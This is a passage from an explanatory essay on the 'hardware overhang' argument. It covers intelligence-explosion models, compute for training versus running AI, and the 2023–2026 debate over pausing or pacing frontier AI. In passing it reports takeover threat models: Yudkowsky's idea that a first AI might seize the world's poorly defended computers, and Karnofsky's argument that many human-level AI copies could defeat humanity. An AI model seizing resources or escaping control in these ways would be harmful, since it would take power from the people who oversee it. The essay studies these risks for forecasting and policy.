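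The third danger was a race between projects. If one project finds the idea six months before its rivals, its lead amounts to half a researcher-year of work if it can run one copy of its AI, 500 if it can run a thousand and 500,000 if it can run a million. The more a project gains by arriving first, the more reason every competitor has to skip a month-long safety test. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), where each team can improve its chance of winning by taking less care. In their model, adding teams could increase the danger, and so could letting teams know how far the others had got.

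However, an overhang also helps the runner-up. If suitable computers are everywhere and only an idea is missing, anyone who steals or guesses the idea can run the AI too. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), Hanson lists information leaks among the things that keep a leader's advantage small. He thought that the transitions to farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than earlier transitions mainly because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky answered that the first AI might take over the world's poorly defended computers and then defend them against the second. So the first-mover advantage depends on how much hardware is available, how well a project keeps its secret, and how quickly it can use its lead.

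### Whether any hardware would be left over

The argument assumes that the first human-level program would need about the same amount of computing power whenever it arrived. But programmers write for the machines they have. A program written in 2040 might reach human level by a crude method that uses all of a 2040 computer's power, leaving none to run copies. One commenter in Katja Grace's reading group made a similar objection to Bostrom, arguing that if hardware is cheap and can partly replace good software, it would be surprising if the project weren't already using a lot of it.

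Suppose that U(C), the least understanding needed to build human-level AI with computing power C, falls steadily as C grows, and that people's understanding rises steadily. AI then arrives when their understanding reaches U(C). With slightly less computing power the builders would have failed, so they have no computing power to spare. An overhang requires either a long stretch over which extra computing power doesn't reduce the understanding needed, or a sudden jump in understanding.

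Yudkowsky feared that each improvement in hardware makes AI easier to build, and he also feared an overhang. These fears are in tension, because the more steadily hardware replaces insight, the smaller the overhang should be. Both can be partly right if U falls in large steps with flat stretches between them, but nobody had evidence that it does.

A wasteful first program also leaves room for improvement. Hanson himself expected the first developers of brain emulations to find efficiency gains of "several orders of magnitude" easily, before further gains became hard. A program that becomes a thousand times more efficient frees as much computing power as fifteen years of hardware doublings. At sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for recent AI, a thousandfold gain would take about four years. People would get more warning than if a thousand copies appeared on the first day,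 but far less than if the gain depended on better chips.

### One large idea or thousands of small ones

Hanson doubted that there would be one big idea to find late in AI's development. In the 2008 debate he imagined a company called UberTool, which builds tools for improving its own tools and plans to keep them secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to get better at improving computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Within a few years he had lost most of his funding, and the tools had not made his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

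Engelbart had several of the key insights long before almost anyone else, but Hanson argued that useful tools also require "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If intelligence also requires many small insights, companies will exploit each one as it appears. By the time the last one arrives, AIs that are almost as good will already be running on the hardware.

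There is a coherent case for the late but smooth arrival that Sandberg found hard to defend. AI can be late because it needs many ideas, and gradual because people use each one immediately. Suppose computing power has run a thousandfold ahead of what AI can use. If one idea lets AI use all of it, the supply of artificial labour rises a thousandfold at once. If it takes ten ideas, each doubling the power AI can use and arriving eighteen months apart, the same increase takes fifteen years.

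Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved too little of what his team did. The team still thought with ordinary human brains, whereas an AI that improved its own thinking would improve everything that depended on that thinking. A calculation in Katja Grace's summary supports him. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spent 0.5% of their working time searching, the company would save 0.05% of its working time. Such feedback is negligible until the tools do most of the work.

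Yudkowsky also pointed to evolution. People and chimpanzees have similar brain anatomy and share most of their DNA, but only people have built cities and computers. This might mean that a few final changes can turn a fairly clever mind into a vastly more capable one. He called the evidence only a light suggestion, because millions of years are long enough for many small changes.

Sudden jumps in technology occur, but they are uncommon. In 2020 AI Impacts reported ten events, including nuclear weapons, that had each advanced some measure of technology by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The researchers had looked for such events, so the list shows that jumps are possible but not how likely one is in AI.

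Yudkowsky and Hanson later disagreed about AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017. It learned only by playing against itself, and after three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that a simple method can quickly overtake a large body of human knowledge. Hanson answered that one program for a narrow kind of problem is weak evidence about general intelligence. The development of language models has so far looked more like what Hanson expected. Even the Transformer became powerful over several years as developers bought more chips, and companies sold each generation of models while they worked on the next.

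### A thousand researchers at the same bottleneck

Shulman and Sandberg's explanation of why AI would come late is hard to reconcile with their claim that it would then arrive fast. If a serial bottleneck keeps extra people from speeding up research, it should also keep extra copies of an AI from doing so. Their argument works only if the bottleneck slows people much more than AIs.

One reply is to use the hardware for speed. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person also gets through a chain of dependent ideas a thousand times as fast, which is why Salamon emphasised speed as well as copying. But extra computing power doesn't always make an AI think faster, because single processors have nearly stopped getting faster and programmers can't split every task among many of them. Some experiments would also take as long as before, a problem the writer Kevin Kelly raised against predictions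 of very rapid progress in general. Sandberg also named experiments, along with investment and available hardware, in a list of seven possible limits on how fast intelligence can amplify itself, which IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* quotes.

Another reply is that finding the first working design might take a rare insight, but improving it might be routine work, with clear tests and many tasks to divide among people. This is possible, but a late arrival is some evidence against it. If researchers needed fifty years longer than expected to find the first idea, that is a reason to suspect that later ideas will be hard to find too.

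The philosopher David Thorstad made a broader case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Economists have estimated that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Another reason is that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather forecasts. He concluded that the defenders of an intelligence explosion had not given nearly enough evidence for such an extraordinary claim.

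Whether diminishing returns would prevent an explosion depends on how steep they are. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published models in 2025 that make the question easier to state. They concern an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, in which AIs do all the research needed to improve AI while the stock of chips stays the same. In simplified form, if S is the efficiency of the software and L is the amount of research labour,

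growth rate of S = k × L^λ × S^(−β).

The constant k sets the overall pace, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. The parameter λ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures the diminishing returns to parallel labour. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5.

On fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers, so L grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ − β). Forethought uses the ratio r = λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

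By this measure, Thorstad's example about chips is less damaging than it looks. Between 1971 and 2014, the density of circuits on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. That makes r about 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but progress would still have accelerated if better chips could have done the research and nothing else had been scarce. But chip makers also needed factories and equipment. For AI software, r may be much lower. Forethought's Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden gave it a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. They thought it about 60% likely that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten.

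In the same model, a hardware overhang that multiplies the number of artificial researchers by 1,000 multiplies the starting pace of research by 1,000^λ. That is a factor of 1,000 if λ is 1, about 32 if λ is 0.5 and only about 4 if λ is 0.2. The overhang speeds up the early part of the process but does not change r, so it cannot turn a process that peters out into one that accelerates. A low λ weakens the argument because it reduces both the initial jump and r.

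Forethought's estimates leave out the computing power needed for experiments, which matters a lot if it is scarce. Artificial researchers and their experiments compete for the same chips. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on AI companies' spending to estimate how well labour can replace computing power in research. In one version of their analysis, labour could replace it easily. In another, which accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, labour could hardly replace it at all. With evidence this mixed, the models are more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

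### Training costs far more than running

Deep learning changed a premise that nobody in the 2010 debate had examined closely. Sandberg assumed that a project with barely enough computing power for the first human-level AI would have little left for copies. That is reasonable if running the AI takes most of the computing power, but with neural networks most of it goes into training, which takes far more than the thousandfold extra computing power that Moravec had imagined.

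For a standard language model with N parameters and a training text of D tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, the approximate costs are:

training = 6 × N × D operations

running = 2 × N operations per token.

Because of backpropagation, training a model takes three times as much computation per token as running it. The computation used to train a model is therefore enough for it to read or write about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the same computation would let it process about 47 trillion. If training such a model takes three months, the same chips could afterwards process about 6 million tokens a second. That is enough to run about 600,000 copies at once, each processing ten tokens a second, a few times as fast as people speak. The real number would be lower, because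 chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it.

In the earlier example, a project would have had to find the idea almost 29 years late to be able to run 600,000 copies. Here the copies come with the first successful training run. Karnofsky applied this reasoning to human-level AI in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He estimated that whoever created the first such system could use the same amount of computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The figure follows if training takes about 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 ops, since

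10^30 / (10^14 × 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year) ≈ 3 × 10^8.

He argued that AIs no smarter than people could be dangerous simply because there were so many of them.

This undermines the comforting half of Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion, because an early arrival that uses all the hardware anyone can afford may still bring a large population of AIs. But it also makes such a population less likely to come as a surprise. Companies already run earlier models on those chips for their customers, so a human-level model would replace a large workforce of slightly weaker ones. The jump would be as big as the difference in quality between the two generations, and people would have had the weaker one as a warning.

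Developers have also found ways to use much more computation when running a model. Reasoning models may produce thousands of tokens before they answer. If a model needed a thousand times as many tokens to do a person's work at a person's pace, the number of copies would fall from 600,000 to 600. The gap between the computation needed to train a model and to run it therefore depends on how AI reaches the human level. The gap is largest if a trained model answers almost at once, and much smaller if it has to search at length for every good idea.

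### A brain in a box

Some people still hold the original view that a missing idea will arrive after the hardware for it. Byrnes defended this view in June 2025 in *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"*. "Foom" is slang from the 2008 debate for a very sudden intelligence explosion. "Brain in a box in a basement" refers to an old picture of how AI would arrive, in which a small team creates a superhuman mind on modest hardware while the rest of the world pays little attention.

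Byrnes points out that people use much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors to do calculus, run companies and fly to the moon, none of which evolution prepared them for. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, a way of learning and planning that works on almost any subject. He thinks language models lack this core and owe much of their ability to imitating what people have written. He expects someone to discover it eventually, perhaps while most of the industry is working on language models.

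He expects progress to be fast after that. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he guesses that making it far better than people at almost everything might take between zero and thirty person-years of research. By his reckoning, *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast built around language models, implies millions of person-years for the same progress. He also expects the new AI to need little computing power, and has estimated elsewhere that 10^14 ops would probably be enough to match a person, the same figure that Moravec reached from the retina.

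On those numbers, the overhang is already enormous. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 ops, could run a million copies of such an AI. Training would not be much of an obstacle either, because thirty years of experience at 10^14 ops comes to about 10^23 operations, a twenty-fifth of what Google used to train PaLM. Experience has to come in order, so a developer could not just divide it among all the chips, but an AI that ran a hundred times as fast as a person would get through thirty years of it in under four months.

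New methods in AI rarely work well at first, but the slow rise of deep learning is weaker evidence against Byrnes than it first appears, because much of the delay came from waiting for better hardware. Neural networks took decades to become useful, and the Transformer needed years of further work before it could write a decent program. During that time, LeCun's convolutional networks had to wait for graphics cards, and language models improved as training budgets grew. An idea that arrived after the hardware it needed would avoid this wait, though debugging and collecting suitable training experience could still take far more than thirty person-years.

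Byrnes's claim that the core is simple is harder to defend. The brain's learning rules may be compact, but Myers's objection to Kurzweil applies here too, since a short description can depend on a lot of machinery it leaves out. Byrnes accepts that older parts of the brain control many specific drives that people are born with. He thinks a capable AI could do without most of them, but that leaving out the ones behind human kindness would make it dangerous. Nobody has built a system that shows whether the core would work as well without those drives.

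Language models also keep acquiring abilities that might have seemed to require the missing core. If they reach the human level first, millions of AIs will already be doing research when Byrnes's idea arrives, and a small team will be less likely to be the only one to notice it. The hardware would no longer be idle, but it could still matter. If the new method needed a thousandth of the computing power for the same work, every data centre that switched to it could run a thousand times as many AIs.

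## What the overhang argument advised, and its later use against pauses

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg considered four options for people who expected a late insight to bring human-level AI suddenly. They could try to get the insight sooner, start with another kind of machine intelligence, prepare for the shock, or stop spare hardware from building up. He had doubts about each. His first recommendation was to check the analysis, which he and Shulman promised to expand into a full paper.

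### Sandberg's four options

The most direct option was to remove the software limits on AI early, so that AI would arrive while hardware was still scarce. Sandberg presumed this would be very hard, because somebody would already have done it if it were easy.

Another was to bring forward whole brain emulation, which Sandberg expected to depend mainly on hardware. People could start at once by working harder on scanning and on the neuroscience that emulation requires. But neuroscience might stall, as AI had, while computers kept improving, so emulations could arrive with an overhang too. Emulation research might also reveal enough about thinking for someone to build AI. Sandberg thought this would be relatively good news if insight was the bottleneck, since AI would then come early and have little spare hardware. Somebody would still have to make the AI safe. He thought emulations had an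 advantage over AI in safety, but that people would at least have more time to work on the problem.

He also considered building institutions that would be ready for an unexpected breakthrough, with researchers who recognised the risk and incentives to limit arms races and the spread of the technology. The time to build them would be when AI was making little progress overall but still had an occasional significant advance, since that pattern would suggest that software was the real limit. But most groups would, almost by definition, not see the breakthrough coming, and few people have much incentive to maintain expensive protection against something that seems unlikely.

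Finally, he mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law, and asked who would want to do that.

Of these options, only slower hardware would both shrink the overhang and leave more time to prepare. Earlier software or emulation would also shrink the overhang, but would leave fewer years to prepare. Institutions would not change when human-level AI arrives or how much spare hardware there is, but they might limit the damage.

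### Early and slow, or late and fast

Giving up years was awkward for people who also wanted more time for safety research. Suppose there are two possible futures, with figures chosen only for illustration:

| | Years before human-level AI | Years from human-level AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | 20 | 15 |
| Late arrival | 50 | 1 |

The late arrival leaves 51 years for safety work and the early one 35, so the late one is better if every year is equally useful. But a year spent working with human-level AI may be worth more than a year spent preparing for it. If it is worth *v* ordinary years, the early arrival is better when

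20 + 15v > 50 + v,

which means when *v* is more than about 2.1.

That assumption is somewhat plausible, because researchers could test real systems, and the systems could do some of the research. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a later post defending the preference for an early arrival, includes the premise that time during the transition is more valuable than time before it. The post also concedes that longer preparation might improve safety more than a slower transition would.

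Someone who prefers the early arrival must be fairly confident that the late one would be fast. It might be fast if the first program used all the available hardware, but slower if developers exploited each new idea as it came. If the late transition has an even chance of taking one year and otherwise takes fifteen, *v* must exceed 4.3 to justify preferring the early arrival. If the chance is 20%, *v* must exceed 10.7. The case for hurrying weakens quickly as confidence in the overhang falls.

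### OpenAI's statement of February 2023

OpenAI took a position close to Sandberg's in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman. The company defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems generally smarter than humans, and wanted a gradual transition to it so that people would have time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and pass regulations.

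The statement distinguished four cases by whether AGI came soon or late and whether the transition to more powerful systems was slow or fast. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI considered an early arrival with a slow transition the safest case. He wrote that an earlier arrival seemed to make coordination easier and a slow transition more likely "due to less of a compute overhang".

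Readers of the post disagreed about what this meant. One objected that companies could still greatly increase their use of computing power over the next few years, so if AGI came very soon, it would arrive before anyone had reached the limit, and the overhang would be large. Another took Altman to mean that if people put off the work for ten years, AGI might run on a small cluster of machines or even a laptop. The first reader suggested distinguishing ten years of continuous research from a ten-year halt after which somebody builds AGI almost immediately. AGI is ten years away in both cases, but Sandberg's argument concerned the first, in which researchers keep trying but lack an idea. The second is the basis of an argument against pausing AI development.

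In the same statement, OpenAI said that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power used for new models. It added that coordination to slow down at critical moments would probably be important.

### What a pause would store up

In December 2023, AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* explained the argument against pausing with a hypothetical ban, in which every country stops all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lifts the ban completely. Chips keep improving during the ban. Once it ends, developers can train models with much more computing power than before, and capabilities rise extremely fast until they return to their old trend. This leaves safety researchers less time with each generation of models and the public less time to adjust.

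In both this argument and the one from 2010, hardware improves while something else holds AI back. But a government chooses to impose a pause, knows when it is due to end, and can extend it or lift it in stages, whereas nobody can control when a missing insight will come. During a pause, researchers could also study the strongest existing models, while Sandberg was worried about a kind of system that nobody had yet seen. He could also assume that chips would keep improving whether or not AI did, because most buyers wanted them for other things. AI companies now buy so many chips that a pause might reduce demand and slow hardware progress too.

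A rough calculation shows how much a pause could store up if chip buying did not slow. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing hardware and that this stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. If a dollar also buys twice as much computing power every two years, the total grows about 3.1-fold a year, or roughly 290-fold in five years. On the scale of model capability that Ho and colleagues devised, that would add

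0.168 × ln 290 ≈ 0.95 units.

The best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year, so the jump would be worth about 21 months of progress. A five-year pause would still have delayed AI by more than three years. Even if extra computation were worth twice as much as Ho and colleagues estimated, the jump would make up only about three and a half of the five years.

To return fully to the old trend, developers would also need the better algorithms and data they would otherwise have found during those years. A ban on only large training runs would let much of that research continue, so it could be followed by a bigger jump than a ban on all progress. Epoch AI also expected purchases to slow in any case, because its best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to build the hardware.

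AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extreme models of what happens when a leading company stops doing bigger training runs and later resumes. In one, the company catches up with where it would have been. In the other, it continues at its old rate, so a one-year pause leaves it a year behind for good. The truth is probably somewhere in between. The closer it is to the first model, the greater the danger of a sudden jump in capability but the less ground the company permanently loses by pausing, so a critic of pauses can't make both objections at full strength.

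### The search for overhangs in other technologies

AI Impacts also tested the argument against history. Its researcher looked at several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries. The researcher was looking for cases where something external interrupted a steady trend, and progress then caught up rapidly because some important input had improved in the meantime. The researcher found no good example.

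The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once private buyers could get them, somebody put one in a car, and the record rose very fast for two years before stalling again just short of the old trend. Few people had spent much money on the record. In a more valuable field, people might have adopted the jet engine sooner, and progress might have been smoother.

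The graph that looked most like an overhang showed the performance of optical cables, which paused and then caught up completely. But the delay had a technical cause. Most new generations of cable needed one major design change, while the fourth needed three that worked only together. Particle accelerators also stalled until someone found a better design. These cases don't support the argument against pausing. They look more like the late arrival that Sandberg described, since progress depended on new ideas and came quickly once people had them. But they lack the other half of his argument, a large supply of a cheaper input that could be used as soon as the idea was found.

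AI Impacts also considered bans that governments had reversed. The United States prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing it. The researcher could not find comparable prices from before and after, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden drop in cost. AI Impacts also looked at nuclear power. The cost of building reactors fell quickly in the 1960s and rose after regulation tightened. Supporters of nuclear power say that looser rules could make reactors ten times cheaper. A full return to the 1960s trend would imply reactors roughly a million times cheaper, which nobody expects.

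The researcher offered some reasons why overhangs might be rare. Governments seldom lift a temporary ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced it the following year. Scientists still work under tighter rules than they did before the halt. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people, and although the investors can return quickly, the skilled people may not. And if the banned technology made up much of the market for its inputs, those inputs will probably improve more slowly. Very fast cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, but AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only one for Google's specialised AI chips.

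A reader of AI Impacts' blog objected that research into the technology itself is usually what limits progress, while AI may be limited by computing power, which will get cheaper with or without a pause. This objection is serious because few inputs have become cheaper as fast as computing, so most of the technologies in the search had little chance to build up an overhang. The land speed record, the one case with both an outside interruption and a dramatically better input, did show some catching up. The researcher allowed in the LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* that something similar might have happened with the size of the US navy between the world wars, but not with the navies of the other great powers.

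AI's recent history may be another example. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the boom that followed ChatGPT as the release of untapped potential. Manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and factories could easily switch to AI chips. The world's supply of AI computing power has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. No ban had caused this overhang, and using it up took years, so it is a better precedent for steep growth than for an overnight jump.

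The search is fair evidence that progress does not usually catch up completely after a pause, but it is weaker evidence about AI in particular. AI Impacts concluded that an overhang was plausible and worth considering, but not the most likely outcome.

### Whether an overhang makes a pause harmful

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a post written in August 2023 and published later, argues that people who mention overhangs often don't make their claim clear. Some mean that a pause would do more harm than good, and others only that it would help less than it seems. The calculation above supports the weaker claim. If a five-year pause causes a jump worth 21 months, people gain five years before the stronger models exist and lose about 1.7 years of gradual experience with them. The pause does harm on balance only if each lost year is worth more than about three of the years gained.

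Yudkowsky had warned of an overhang, but he rejects the conclusion that people should hurry. He and Nate Soares call it suicidal in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that using all the available hardware does not guarantee a gradual transition. An AI that needs a large share of the world's computing power might still discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allow a thousand faster and smarter AIs to run. They point out that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. The comparison shows that AI could become much more efficient, but not how quickly an AI could find the improvements.

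They also deny that building stronger AIs as early as possible teaches people how to make them safe. They think nobody is close to knowing how to give an AI reliable goals, and that much of the work has to happen in sequence, so experimenting on more systems can't make up for lost years. This is a reason to give the years of preparation more weight when comparing early and late arrivals.

Their last point is that Altman used the argument in 2023 and then rushed to build much more computing capacity. A LessWrong reader had made the same complaint when Altman was raising money to manufacture AI chips, and suspected that the argument was a rationalisation. Buying chips and using them immediately does not by itself create an overhang, because no capacity sits idle. But someone who fears that spare computing power will make a later transition faster has little reason to increase the world's capacity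 to produce it. This counts against Altman's sincerity more than against the argument, which Sandberg had made without a commercial interest in chips.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats built-up progress as one of several real trade-offs, but still concludes that people should try hard to gain the ability to restrain AI development, since even limited or temporary success could make a significant difference.

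### The slowdown debate of 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman, too, had been discussing a "need" to slow development. This was a change of emphasis from 2023, when he had already foreseen slowing down at critical moments.

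The main objections to an immediate pause that year were that coordination is too hard, that the benefits of AI are too great to delay, and that AI has too little potential for a pause to be necessary. Mowshowitz listed these as the three basic objections in *The Pacing of the Frontier* in August, and none of them is about overhangs. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, recounts that OpenAI did stop its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. The problems she raises are that rivals gain ground while one company waits, and that better methods weaken any limit on computing power.

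*The scramble*, a post in favour of pacing, imagines an American president who suddenly decides to act on superintelligence and needs an interim deal with China lasting about three months. The questions for his advisers include whether chips that pile up during the slowdown would create a dangerous compute overhang, and whether a deal should therefore limit them too. The post leaves these questions open. At the growth rate used above, three months would add about a third to a company's computing power, equivalent to roughly one month of progress. The overhang matters much more for the lasting agreement that is supposed to follow.

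*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, suggests that the government could pause frontier development by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A milder version would reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose results the companies must publish. Either rule would keep the chips in use, but companies could switch them back to training once it ended. The group worries that during a full pause, companies might stockpile training data while their engineers kept making existing models cheaper to run. This kind of progress could build up even if companies bought no more chips.

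Much of the debate was about China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow American work. It argues that American companies could give up much of their computing power and lose less ground than people expect, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computation. This also limits the jump after a pause, since a company needs a very large stockpile of chips to gain even a few steps.

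Investors disagreed about whether a slowdown would reduce demand for chips. In September, Altman and Elon Musk endorsed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow down. The Business Times' *AI slowdown calls from Anthropic, OpenAI may weigh on chip stocks* then quoted the strategist Billy Leung, who thought the agreement did not really change spending on chips, power and infrastructure. If he was right, chips would keep accumulating during a pause. Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?* attributed growing demand to better models and wider use, and judged that a real slowdown would threaten the first. The investment firm still expected the boom to continue, partly because it doubted that the companies would slow down much.

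By November there was a financial reason to expect companies to buy fewer chips. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, cited an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. They blamed that gap, rather than the prospect of regulation, for the fall in AI stocks that had begun before the American elections. If companies cut their orders, a pause would leave a smaller stockpile of chips than the calculation above assumes.
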